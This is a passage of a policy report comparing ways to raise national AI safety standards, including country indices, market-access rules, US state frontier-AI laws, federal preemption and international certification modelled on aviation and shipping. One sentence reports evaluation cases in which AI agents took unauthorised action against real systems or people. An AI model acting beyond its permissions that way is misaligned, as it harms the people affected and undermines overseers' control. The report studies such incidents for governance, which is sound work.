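Zeng's group had already ranked 40 countries in February 2025, in the *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, 2025). The United States came first with 76.0 out of 100, followed by Britain (74.6), China (72.7) and South Korea (70.3), and Peru came last with 15.8. Zeng wrote in the introduction that he did not want to sort countries into paragons and laggards, but the chart of overall scores lists them from highest to lowest. The index grew out of a broader project that began with a pilot of 14 countries, according to *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

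Some of the scoring is odd. The index lists Argentina's Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security as a national AI safety institution, but the country's security ministry created the unit in 2024 to use AI against crime, for instance by predicting offences from past data, not to test AI for dangers. Argentina came 13th, just ahead of Italy, although it had taken part in none of the ten international activities that the index counts. Counting the unit as a safety institution probably improved Argentina's ranking.

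A more serious problem is that countries with more recorded AI incidents get lower scores. An OECD monitor compiles these records from news reports, so a country with a free press loses points for failures that a secretive one could hide. The 2026 assessment instead gives credit for publishing incidents, so a government trying to do well on both would face conflicting incentives.

At least one country's rank attracted press attention. Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety* presented the result as a national achievement and claimed that the kingdom produced 8.3% of the world's AI safety research. That figure was actually the share of Saudi AI papers that dealt with safety. The index counted 217 Saudi safety papers out of about 33,000 worldwide, or roughly 0.7%. The coverage suggests that a good rank has some value to a government, but it provides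 no evidence that the rank led Saudi Arabia to change anything.

### Do rankings change what states do?

The best evidence that rankings influence governments comes from the World Bank's Doing Business index, which measured how easy it was to start and run a company. The Bank began publishing the data in 2003 and added an overall ranking two years later. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) found in *The Power of Ranking* that states responded to being publicly ranked and that some reorganised their bureaucracies to improve their position. An experiment with American portfolio managers supported the idea that rank can affect how investors see a country.

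India's government ran a long effort across several ministries to climb the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, and ranked its own states against one another to press them to improve too. India rose from 142nd place in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. However, the index measured conditions in only two Indian cities, Delhi and Mumbai, and Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development argued in 2018 that changes in method explained much of the rise up to that point.

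The index may also have measured the wrong thing. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared the time that official procedures should take, according to Doing Business, with the time companies said they had actually taken. The official figures were a poor guide to what companies experienced. Where enforcement was weak, companies often made deals with officials instead of following the rules. A government could therefore improve its rank by rewriting a procedure that few companies followed.

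The index's success also gave governments a reason to put pressure on the Bank. The Bank suspended the index in 2020 after finding irregularities in the data, and ended it in September 2021. An investigation by the law firm WilmerHale concluded that staff had altered China's data under pressure from senior officials, at a time when the Bank wanted Chinese support for a capital increase. The changes raised China's rank from 85th to 78th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, disputed the investigation's account of her role. The publisher of an AI index would likewise need protection from the countries it grades, especially if it depends on them for money.

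The World Bank replaced its Doing Business index with Business Ready, which has no overall ranking. Business Ready gives separate scores for the rules, for public services and for how efficiently both work in practice, and it includes surveys of companies. An AI safety index could likewise publish one grade for what the law requires and another for what the institution has been observed to do.

Grades can influence governments without a ranking. Since 2001, the US State Department has published an annual report that places countries in tiers according to their efforts against human trafficking. Countries in the lowest tier can also lose some American aid. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Kelley and Simmons found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report included them, and when it put them on a watch list. Kelley's *Scorecard Diplomacy* (2017) attributes much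 of the effect to the diplomacy around the grades. Embassy staff can discuss a poor grade with ministers throughout the year and explain what would improve it. A think tank that publishes an AI index has no embassies, so it will probably get a weaker response.

Passing a law is also the easiest response for a government to show the graders, but it does not guarantee that police will investigate or courts will convict. Politics affects the grades too. Reuters reported in 2015 that senior American diplomats had overruled the State Department's trafficking experts on the ratings of 14 countries.

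### High scores before a pandemic

A safety index should predict how well countries cope in an emergency, but few indices have been tested this way. COVID-19 tested the Global Health Security Index within months of its launch. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit had scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States ranked first, Britain second and New Zealand 35th. In the first years of the pandemic, New Zealand had far fewer deaths per capita than the United States or Britain.

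Three countries are a small sample, but a study of 177 countries reached a similar conclusion. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) found no meaningful link between countries' scores on preparedness indices and their rates of infection or of death among the infected. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

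Ledesma and colleagues (2023) later disagreed in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. After adjusting for the age of each population and for unrecorded deaths, they found that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality. Some of them had worked on the index, so they had an interest in the answer, but their objection is fair because countries with poor health systems miss many deaths and can look safer than they are. The same problem will arise with AI, since a country with good investigators will find more incidents than one that doesn't look for them.

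Government exercises gave Britain and the United States better information about their pandemic preparedness than the index did. In 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic in Britain. The organisers concluded that the country's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. In 2019, an American exercise called Crimson Contagion found confusion about which federal agencies were responsible for what. The two countries would soon top the index, but neither government published its findings before the pandemic. The British report came out in October 2020.

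### Measures that are harder to fake

For AI, cosmetic compliance is easy when grades are based on documents. It is harder when someone has to perform a task in front of an assessor, and harder still when they don't know that the task is a test. Medical laboratories have been tested without their knowledge. In *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone sent prepared urine samples to 13 American laboratories through clinics, so that they looked like ordinary patients' samples. The share of cocaine-positive samples that a laboratory missed ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers also found that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests.

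One way to compare AI safety institutes would be to give several of them the same model with a hidden flaw and record which ones find it. This could build on the joint tests of AI agents that an international network of these institutes has already run. Those tests are meant to improve methods, though, and institutes might share less with one another if someone used the results to rank them.

Live tests also carry risks. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Testers need secure facilities, skilled staff and the developer's cooperation, and independent evaluators complain that developers often give them days rather than weeks for testing. Publishing exactly what an institute missed could help attackers, so outsiders might see only a grade.

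Exercises test, among other things, whether agencies can reach one another and agree on who decides. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh point to Polaris II, a multinational exercise that the World Health Organization held in April 2026, as a model for AI. Their criteria give credit for holding an exercise, whatever its result, so a country with an emergency plan, a coordination agreement and one disastrous exercise would still reach tier A for emergency response. Grading the result would be more informative, but it would give governments a reason to choose easy scenarios or keep the exercise secret, as Britain and the United States did with their pandemic findings. To prevent this, an outside body would have to write the scenario and the participants agree in advance to publish at least a summary.

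Peer review is a compromise between reading documents and running a live test. The International Atomic Energy Agency organises reviews in which senior regulators from several countries spend about two weeks with a nuclear regulator, interviewing staff and watching inspections. Reviewers can ask follow-up questions and notice when a procedure exists only on paper. But they can't make a government fix the problems they find, and they tend to be polite, partly because their own agencies will be reviewed later. Reviewers who assessed Japan in 2007 praised its legal framework as comprehensive and recommended clarifying the roles of its two nuclear safety bodies. Four years later, the Fukushima accident exposed serious weaknesses in Japanese regulation.

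Testing every indicator this way would be impractical, because 22 indicators in 24 countries would require 528 tests. A more practical system could use documents for the lower tiers and require a test only from countries that claim tier S or A. For incident reporting, that would currently mean six tests. An assessor could, with a minister's consent but without warning the staff on duty, send a fictional report through each official channel on a Saturday night and time how long it takes for someone qualified to call back.

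## Market access and the spread of stricter AI rules

Losing access to a large market costs a company money, a more concrete penalty than the embarrassment a poor ranking may cause a government. When a large market admits only products that meet a strict standard, foreign companies must comply or give up the sales, and some find it simplest to meet the standard everywhere. The threat of exclusion also reduces the lead g in the two-state game.

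### How a rule crosses a border

The process starts with a company deciding how many versions of its product to make. Suppose it earns $100 million a year in a strict market and would have to spend $30 million a year to comply there. It stays because it would still earn $70 million. Selling the compliant version elsewhere would cost it another $10 million a year in running costs and lost customers, while maintaining a second, laxer version would cost $25 million. The company therefore sells the compliant version everywhere, and people in countries with no rule of their own get the safer product.

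If a second version cost only $5 million, the company would make two versions, and the rule would have no effect abroad. The company would leave the strict market if compliance cost $120 million.

Other governments may then copy the rule. A company that already meets a strict standard abroad loses little if its home government adopts the same one, and may gain an advantage over rivals that sell only at home. It may therefore stop opposing the rule or even lobby for it. Officials may also copy a foreign law because they think it is good, because a trade agreement encourages it, or because drafting a new one takes years. Lawyers call the spread among companies a de facto effect and the spread among governments a de jure effect, and either can happen without the other.

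### California's cars

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, described the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995), using car exhaust as his main example. California had severe smog and began to limit emissions from new cars before the federal government did. In 1967, Congress barred other states from setting their own limits but let California apply for permission to keep stricter ones. In 1977, it allowed other states to adopt California's limits, provided they copied them exactly. In 1990, Congress raised the national limits to roughly California's level, and California could again set stricter ones. By 1994, twelve eastern states were asking to use its newer standards.

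The effect also reached Europe. German carmakers sold many cars in California and had learned to build cleaner ones. In the 1980s they were more willing to accept strict European limits than French and Italian makers of small cars, who had less experience with the technology.

California could not have done this with a large market alone. It also needed permission from the federal government, which can withdraw it. In June 2025, President Trump signed resolutions cancelling several of the state's permissions, including the one for its plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035, and California sued.

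### When Brussels can regulate the world

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, extended Vogel's argument to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). She set out five conditions under which companies will apply one jurisdiction's rules worldwide:

1. The market is so large that companies would lose more by leaving than by complying.
2. The regulator has the expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules.
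3. The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so that a company following them usually satisfies other governments too.
4. The targets of the rules cannot move away. A company can change its legal home, as the Delaware debate showed, but European consumers stay in Europe.
5. The company cannot cheaply divide its production or its services between markets.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, shows why the last condition matters. When it took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights in it to customers worldwide. Facebook promised similar privacy controls to everyone, but changed its contracts so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America no longer came under its Irish subsidiary and lost the GDPR's protection. Facebook could offer the same settings everywhere while leaving only users in Europe with the legal right to complain about them.

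The cost of offering different versions of an AI product in different markets depends on what the rule governs. Because training a frontier model is so expensive, a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for Europe. Rules about training or protecting a model from theft should therefore spread easily. Rules about what a chatbot shows its users may not spread as easily, because a developer can switch a feature on or off depending on the user's location.

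Some AI disclosure rules inform foreign regulators more than others. Anyone can read a safety framework or an audit summary once the developer publishes it. California, however, keeps incident reports out of public records. Its law lets officials share them with the federal government and state bodies but does not mention foreign governments. A British or Indian regulator may therefore learn nothing from an accident that a company reported to California.

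Control over sales also gives a government little power over a model that is not for sale. Developers use their newest models internally, sometimes for months before release, and a dangerous model could cause harm in that time.

### Does trade carry standards upwards?

Research on other kinds of regulation suggests that trade can raise standards if customers' standards are high. In *Racing to the Bottom?* (2006), Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski studied the adoption of ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for how companies manage their environmental impact, in 108 countries over seven years. Companies were more likely to adopt it when it was already common in their country's main export markets. However, ISO 14001 certifies a company's procedures but doesn't limit its pollution, so a certificate doesn't prove that a factory has become cleaner.

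Brian Greenhill, Layna Mosley and Prakash found a similar pattern for workers' rights in *Trade-Based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (2009), which covered 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. Countries that exported to countries with strong labour rights tended to have stronger rights themselves, while the total amount of trade mattered less. The effect was clearer in labour laws than in how employers treated workers. This fits Davies and Vadlamannati's finding that countries compete through weak enforcement, and suggests that market access may improve AI laws more than it improves the institutions that enforce them.

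Trade can also spread lower standards. Christopher Adolph, Vanessa Quince and Prakash found signs in *The Shanghai Effect* (2017) that exporting more to China weakened labour practices in African countries. Kai Purnhagen and Justus Wesseler argued in *The Icarus Effect in EU Law* (2026) that if strict EU rules are expensive to comply with and other markets are attractive, companies will sell elsewhere, and the EU will lose some of the market power that made its rules spread.

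These studies mostly concern manufactured goods and factory work, where many competing exporters depend on foreign buyers. In frontier AI, a few developers supply the whole world, and a government that wants their newest model may need them as much as they need its market.

### A forecast for the AI Act

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied Bradford's conditions to the EU's AI Act two years before it became law. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to apply parts of the Act worldwide and some governments to copy it. Their main predictions concerned "high-risk" systems, an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They thought companies were especially likely to sell compliant medical devices and tools for managing workers outside Europe. If complying meant changing a basic feature early in development, a company that sold a non-compliant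 version elsewhere would have to maintain two products. They expected a weaker effect for credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

Nobody can yet test this part of the forecast. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that took effect that July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. In 2025, the Commission had also dropped a separate proposal on AI liability. Bradford's third condition requires rules stricter than those elsewhere, and the EU has become less willing to impose them.

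General-purpose models played a smaller part in the forecast. The Commission's original proposal did not treat them as high-risk, but Siegmann and Anderljung noted that lawmakers might add duties for them. Lawmakers did, and the duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models, order a model off the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It has held these powers for only four months, which is too short to judge how well it uses them.

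Most leading Western developers signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories generally use one safety framework for their models wherever they sell them. The largest developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, so this may be less of a Brussels effect than it appears. Better evidence of EU influence would be a company that wanted to weaken its framework but kept it unchanged for fear of a European fine.

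Other governments have copied the EU selectively. South Korea's general AI law, in force since January 2026, follows the EU in placing extra duties on higher-risk uses, but its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). Its threshold for the most powerful models is 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's. Vietnam passed a risk-based law in December 2025, and Brazil's Senate had approved a similar bill a year earlier. Japan chose a law without penalties, and a Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025.

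Colorado is the clearest case of a state copying European rules and then retreating. Its 2024 AI Act, like the European one, placed duties on high-risk systems. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the US Justice Department, the governor signed a weaker replacement based mainly on notices to the public. The privacy group EPIC, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

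The forecast was probably too optimistic about governments and remains unproven for companies. But Siegmann and Anderljung also mentioned in passing that California's AI rules might shape American federal ones, and there is now more evidence of that.

### Three state laws, clause by clause

California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier-AI laws within about a year of one another. The California and New York texts, published in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) and by the New York State Senate, are nearly identical for pages at a time. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. They also use the same words to define catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The table compares the main duties in the three laws.

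| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue above which the fullest duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| What developers must publish | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model | The same | The same, with machine-readable summaries, plus audit results |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
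| Deadline when someone's life is in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for audits and reports on new models |

New York's law is stricter than California's in several ways. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each danger, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. Both states require large developers to send officials a summary of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. A developer can choose a different schedule in California, but needs the state's agreement to do so in New York. New York also requires large developers to register,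 disclose their main owners and pay the costs of the office that oversees them, which can write further rules.

SB 53 protects employees who report dangers and requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for those reports. The law New York's governor signed in December 2025 also protected employees from retaliation, as the National Law Review explained, but the final version has no such section, so employees there must rely on the state's general employment law.

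Illinois set the same fines as New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It also kept the 72-hour deadline and added the audit, while California deals with private AI auditors in separate legislation. In Illinois, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the machine-readable summaries are meant to help outsiders check a developer's claims about its models.

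Each state therefore copied most of the previous law and tightened part of it, but legislators also weakened both California's SB 53 and New York's law. While SB 53 was going through the legislature, its maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million and it lost its protection for contractors who report dangers, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to cases in which someone is harmed. New York's law, as first signed, covered the theft of a model, its unauthorised use and a critical failure of its controls. In March 2026 the state replaced that list with California's. Neither law now requires a developer to report the theft of a frontier model as a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt.

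California's example weakened New York's law on some points, though the final law is still stricter than California's overall. Once another state has a milder law in force, companies can propose it as an obvious compromise. In Illinois, legislators amended the audit clauses to address concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators and others, and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The amended bill still went further than California's or New York's law, but the first audit is more than a year away.

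### Has anyone left?

Opponents of strict state laws often warn that companies will move away or stop offering their products. In December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said that inconsistent rules weigh most on smaller businesses and could lead some services to withdraw from certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This was a prediction, and the frontier laws largely don't cover small businesses.

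No frontier developer appears to have moved its headquarters or withheld a model because of SB 53, RAISE or SB 315, although a company might delay a product without explaining why. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California, but they were responding to political resistance to the company's restructuring, and OpenAI said it had no plans to leave the state.

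A developer would gain little by moving, because New York's law applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. A developer in Texas with customers in Manhattan still has to comply, which meets Bradford's fourth condition. Compliance also costs little compared with leaving, since the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.005% of a year's sales, while a 3% fine under the EU's AI Act would be $600 million.

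In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Its main concern was how data protection law applied to training on Europeans' posts, not the safety duties in the AI Act. Still, the decision shows that a frontier developer will sometimes withhold a product from a market of 450 million people.

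American states have only briefly tested whether they can raise standards without driving AI companies away, and the requirements so far have been easy to meet. Only California's law was in force during 2026, and the most expensive new duty, the Illinois audit, doesn't begin until 2028. If developers accept that audit and keep selling in Illinois, it will be much stronger evidence that a state can raise standards without losing companies.

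### Whether Congress should override the states

The Trump administration wants federal preemption for AI, meaning a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In March 2026 it asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep their general laws against fraud and their powers to protect children. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, objected to "a growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Supporters of preemption in Congress add that this patchwork could make the United States fall behind China.

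There is a reasonable argument for one national law. Models cross state lines, and a disaster's effects would too, so it seems odd for Illinois or New York to decide how a company in San Francisco should prevent one. The three state laws also partly overlap. After a serious incident, a developer may have to report to California's emergency services office, New York's financial regulator, and both the emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois, under two different deadlines.

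Industry's estimate of the cost is less persuasive. The CCIA's chief economist calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the CCIA's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but almost none of them can have been about frontier safety, because Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53, signed that September, as the country's first frontier safety law. The frontier laws are also so similar that a developer can meet most of their requirements with the same documents.

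Critics of preemption argue that states have acted because Congress has not. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, called the states laboratories of democracy and objected to a proposed three-year freeze on their laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Illinois's audit requirement supports his point about laboratories, since other states will be able to see whether it works. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections.

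Congress could satisfy much of both arguments with a floor, which would set a national minimum and let states go further. Harm that crosses borders justifies a minimum, but it doesn't justify stopping a state from demanding more. A ceiling would prevent both a race to the bottom and the copying that raised standards in New York and Illinois. Industry can fairly object that a floor leaves it with different rules in different states. The 1977 car-emissions compromise suggests that Congress could address this by setting one federal standard and letting states choose only between that and one stricter alternative, so that developers would never face more than two standards.

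Congress has repeatedly failed to settle whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A June 2026 draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, combined national safety duties with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The draft used the same $500 million revenue threshold as the three states. It was stricter than their laws in some respects, requiring audits every six months and setting fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

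This fits Vogel's California effect, in which a national government adopts a rule that large states tried first. Companies that already comply with the state rule also have less reason to resist the national one. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

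In July, the safety duties moved into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal duties a minimum that states could exceed. The change raises the difficult question of who decides which law is stricter, for instance if a state demands faster incident reports but less frequent audits.

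By December 2026, Congress had not passed the bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats had won both houses in the November elections and would take control in January, which made a federal minimum that states could exceed more likely than a federal limit on state rules. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect on 1 January, and Fiefia planned to bring back a Utah bill with similar duties on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers, according to Keith.

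## Certifying countries and excluding those that fail

The market-access rules described so far apply to a company or its product. A government could instead assess the country a product comes from, and admit AI from there only if that country regulates its developers properly. Jurisdictional certification is an international body's finding that a country's regulation meets a common standard. A country that fails loses trade, so even a government that worries little about accidents has a financial reason to build a working safety institution.

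### The proposed International AI Organization

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the main proposal of this kind. A group of governments would found an International AI Organization (IAIO) to write minimum standards, certify countries whose laws meet them and whose regulators can enforce them, and help countries that fall short. Members would penalise uncertified countries through their own laws, since the IAIO itself could not punish anyone. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from those countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them.

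The standards might require three kinds of licence: one for companies that train large models, one for developing and deploying each frontier model, and one for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. Trager and colleagues suggested licensing models trained with more than 10^24 operations, but expected to adjust the figure over time. California later chose a threshold 100 times higher.

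The IAIO would normally inspect a country's regulator, and the regulator would oversee the companies, because IAIO inspectors who examined a leading developer directly could learn its training methods and carry them abroad. A country too small to run its own agency could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but the country would still have to impose any penalties itself.

Sanctions often fail because each government would rather let others bear the cost of imposing them. In the stronger version of the proposal, a country can get a certificate only if it bans AI from uncertified countries. Enforcement then becomes the default, and governments have to act together to avoid it. However, Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one large market left, others could follow.

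*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) places checks on a country's regulation between self-reporting by governments, as under the Paris climate agreement, and international inspections of data centres, like those carried out at nuclear reactors. Checking regulation is less intrusive than inspecting data centres, and so easier for governments to accept, but it reveals less about what developers are doing.

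Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the regime and let trade draw in other countries. Ho and colleagues agree that a small club can make decisions more easily, but warn that it may struggle to recruit other countries later.

### One country's path to a certificate

Suppose a mid-sized country's AI companies earn $400 million a year from exports, and regulation good enough for certification would cost the country $160 million a year in staff, compliance and delay. These invented figures show how the country's incentives change at each step.

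If IAIO members buy three quarters of the exports, exclusion would cost $300 million a year, so the government applies. If they buy only a quarter, exclusion would cost $100 million a year and the government stays out. The government breaks even when members buy 40%. Its decision therefore depends heavily on the size of the founders' combined market, and each large country that joins makes joining more attractive to the rest.

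**Inspection.** Assessors read the country's law and ask for evidence that officials apply it, such as licences they have refused. The government wants to pass with as little effort as possible, so it offers its best files and may borrow staff from other agencies during the inspection. Assessors can limit this cosmetic compliance by choosing the files themselves and interviewing developers in private.

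The country has a good law, but it fails certification because its regulator has only five employees, none of whom has ever tested a model. Once the import bans begin, its companies lose $300 million a year. The government can reform, look for other customers or lobby friendly members for a delay. A company can also move to a certified country, and that threat adds to the pressure on the government.

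Companies that opposed a stronger regulator now want one quickly. If the IAIO's monitoring service cuts the annual cost from $160 million to $100 million, the government may well use it instead of hiring and training its own experts.

Once a country is certified, its exports resume and it bans AI from countries that have not passed. Its companies have paid to comply, so they benefit from keeping laxer rivals out. But the government gains nothing by doing more than the minimum, and it may let its regulator weaken until the next inspection is due.

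### Making chips the condition

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes restricting the supply of chips instead of the sale of AI. His model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars its parties from exporting nuclear material to states that don't accept international safeguards. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country unless an international agency had found its regulation of frontier AI adequate. Unlike the IAIO, this agency would also monitor companies and data centres, and might eventually inspect them.

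A chip ban needs few participants because, according to Belfield, the companies that control the supply chain are based in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Buyers can't avoid the ban for long by stockpiling, because each generation of chips soon becomes outdated. The ban would also deter a country from becoming what he calls a "compute haven", the equivalent of a tax haven for developers who want lax rules. It wouldn't disrupt ordinary trade, since fewer than one in 400,000 chips would be covered.

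Belfield concedes that a ban would encourage smuggling, divide the world into countries that may have the chips and countries that may not, and antagonise China. He replies that American export controls already do all three, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way back in. He also expected those controls to last because both American parties supported them, but that support has proved less firm than he expected. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China if the American government received a share of the revenue. Selling access this way will make it harder for the government to insist that countries meet safety standards in return for chips.

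Technical progress also weakens the ban. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a capability that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in four years. Withholding chips can keep a country away from the frontier, but it only delays the country's access to any particular dangerous capability.

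### Aviation

Aviation is the closest working precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. National authorities can bar an airline from their airspace, though ICAO itself cannot ground one.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run its own assessments since 1992. It visits a foreign regulator and checks its laws, inspectors and licensing against ICAO standards. Countries that meet the standards are placed in Category 1, and those that don't are placed in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on those flights under their own flight codes. These restrictions are milder than the IAIO's import ban, so they are probably easier to use against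 a friendly country.

The FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021. Mexican airlines could not add American routes, while their American competitors could, just as travel was recovering from the pandemic. Mexico changed its aviation law in 2023 and regained its Category 1 rating that September. The FAA also downgraded India, in January 2014. India created new posts for flight inspectors and regained its rating in 14 months.

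Thailand took more than nine years, from December 2015 to April 2025, to reverse the US downgrade of its aviation safety rating. No Thai airline was flying to the United States when the downgrade came. Thailand resolved a 2015 ICAO warning in a little over two years. That warning was more urgent because Japan and South Korea had responded to the audit behind it by blocking new flights from Thai airlines. The difference fits the hypothetical country's calculation, in which reform depends on how much trade the members control.

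These cases show that a rating can make a government reform its regulator, but not how many accidents the reforms prevented. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, the year governments agreed to create ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although airlines carried several thousand times as many passengers. Jet engines, radar and better training also came in during those 75 years, so certification can account for only part of the improvement.

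ICAO also arranges help for countries that fail. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and the country resolved a significant safety concern. A government can be willing to reform but lack the money or expertise to do it.

Certification works less well when the failure occurs in a country everyone trusts. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA had approved the aircraft, and regulators elsewhere had largely relied on its judgement. The American government would be in a similar position to the FAA under the IAIO, because so many frontier developers are based in the United States. If its regulator missed a dangerous flaw, every country that accepted the American certificate would let in the flawed system.

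### Ships and their flags

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a country that is responsible for its safety, and some countries sell registration to foreign owners with few checks. The International Maritime Organization audits these flag states, but port officials do most of the enforcement. Under the Paris Memorandum, a 1982 agreement among mainly European maritime authorities, inspectors board foreign ships and detain any with serious defects until the owner makes repairs.

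The Paris authorities then grade each flag by how often they detained its ships over three years. They treat a detention rate of 7% as normal and allow a margin for chance. For *N* inspections, a flag goes on the blacklist if its detentions exceed

0.07*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × *N*)

and on the white list if they fall below the same expression with both plus signs changed to minus signs. Flags in between are grey. With 100 inspections, 12 detentions put a flag on the blacklist and two or fewer put it on the white list. With 1,000 inspections, the limits are 84 and 56, so the grey band narrows as evidence accumulates.

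Shipowners save time and money by registering under a good flag. Inspectors examine high-risk ships about every six months and low-risk ships every two to three years, and a ship can count as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list. Port authorities can refuse entry to ships they have detained repeatedly, and they do so sooner if the flag is on the black list.

Because the lists are based on what inspectors found aboard ships, a flag state can't improve its grade by rewriting its laws. AI regulators could test models from each country and count the failures, but there are too few frontier models for this to work. Under the Paris formula, a flag needs about 50 inspections with no detentions to reach the white list. A country whose developers had released ten models, all of them safe, would still be on the grey list.

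Inspections seem to improve ships. Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff found in 2008 that after port officials inspected a ship, it had substantially fewer defects at its next inspection. It is harder to tell whether the lists improve the flag states, because a shipowner can respond to a blacklisting by changing flags. The blacklisted registry then loses the fees, but the ship may remain in the same condition.

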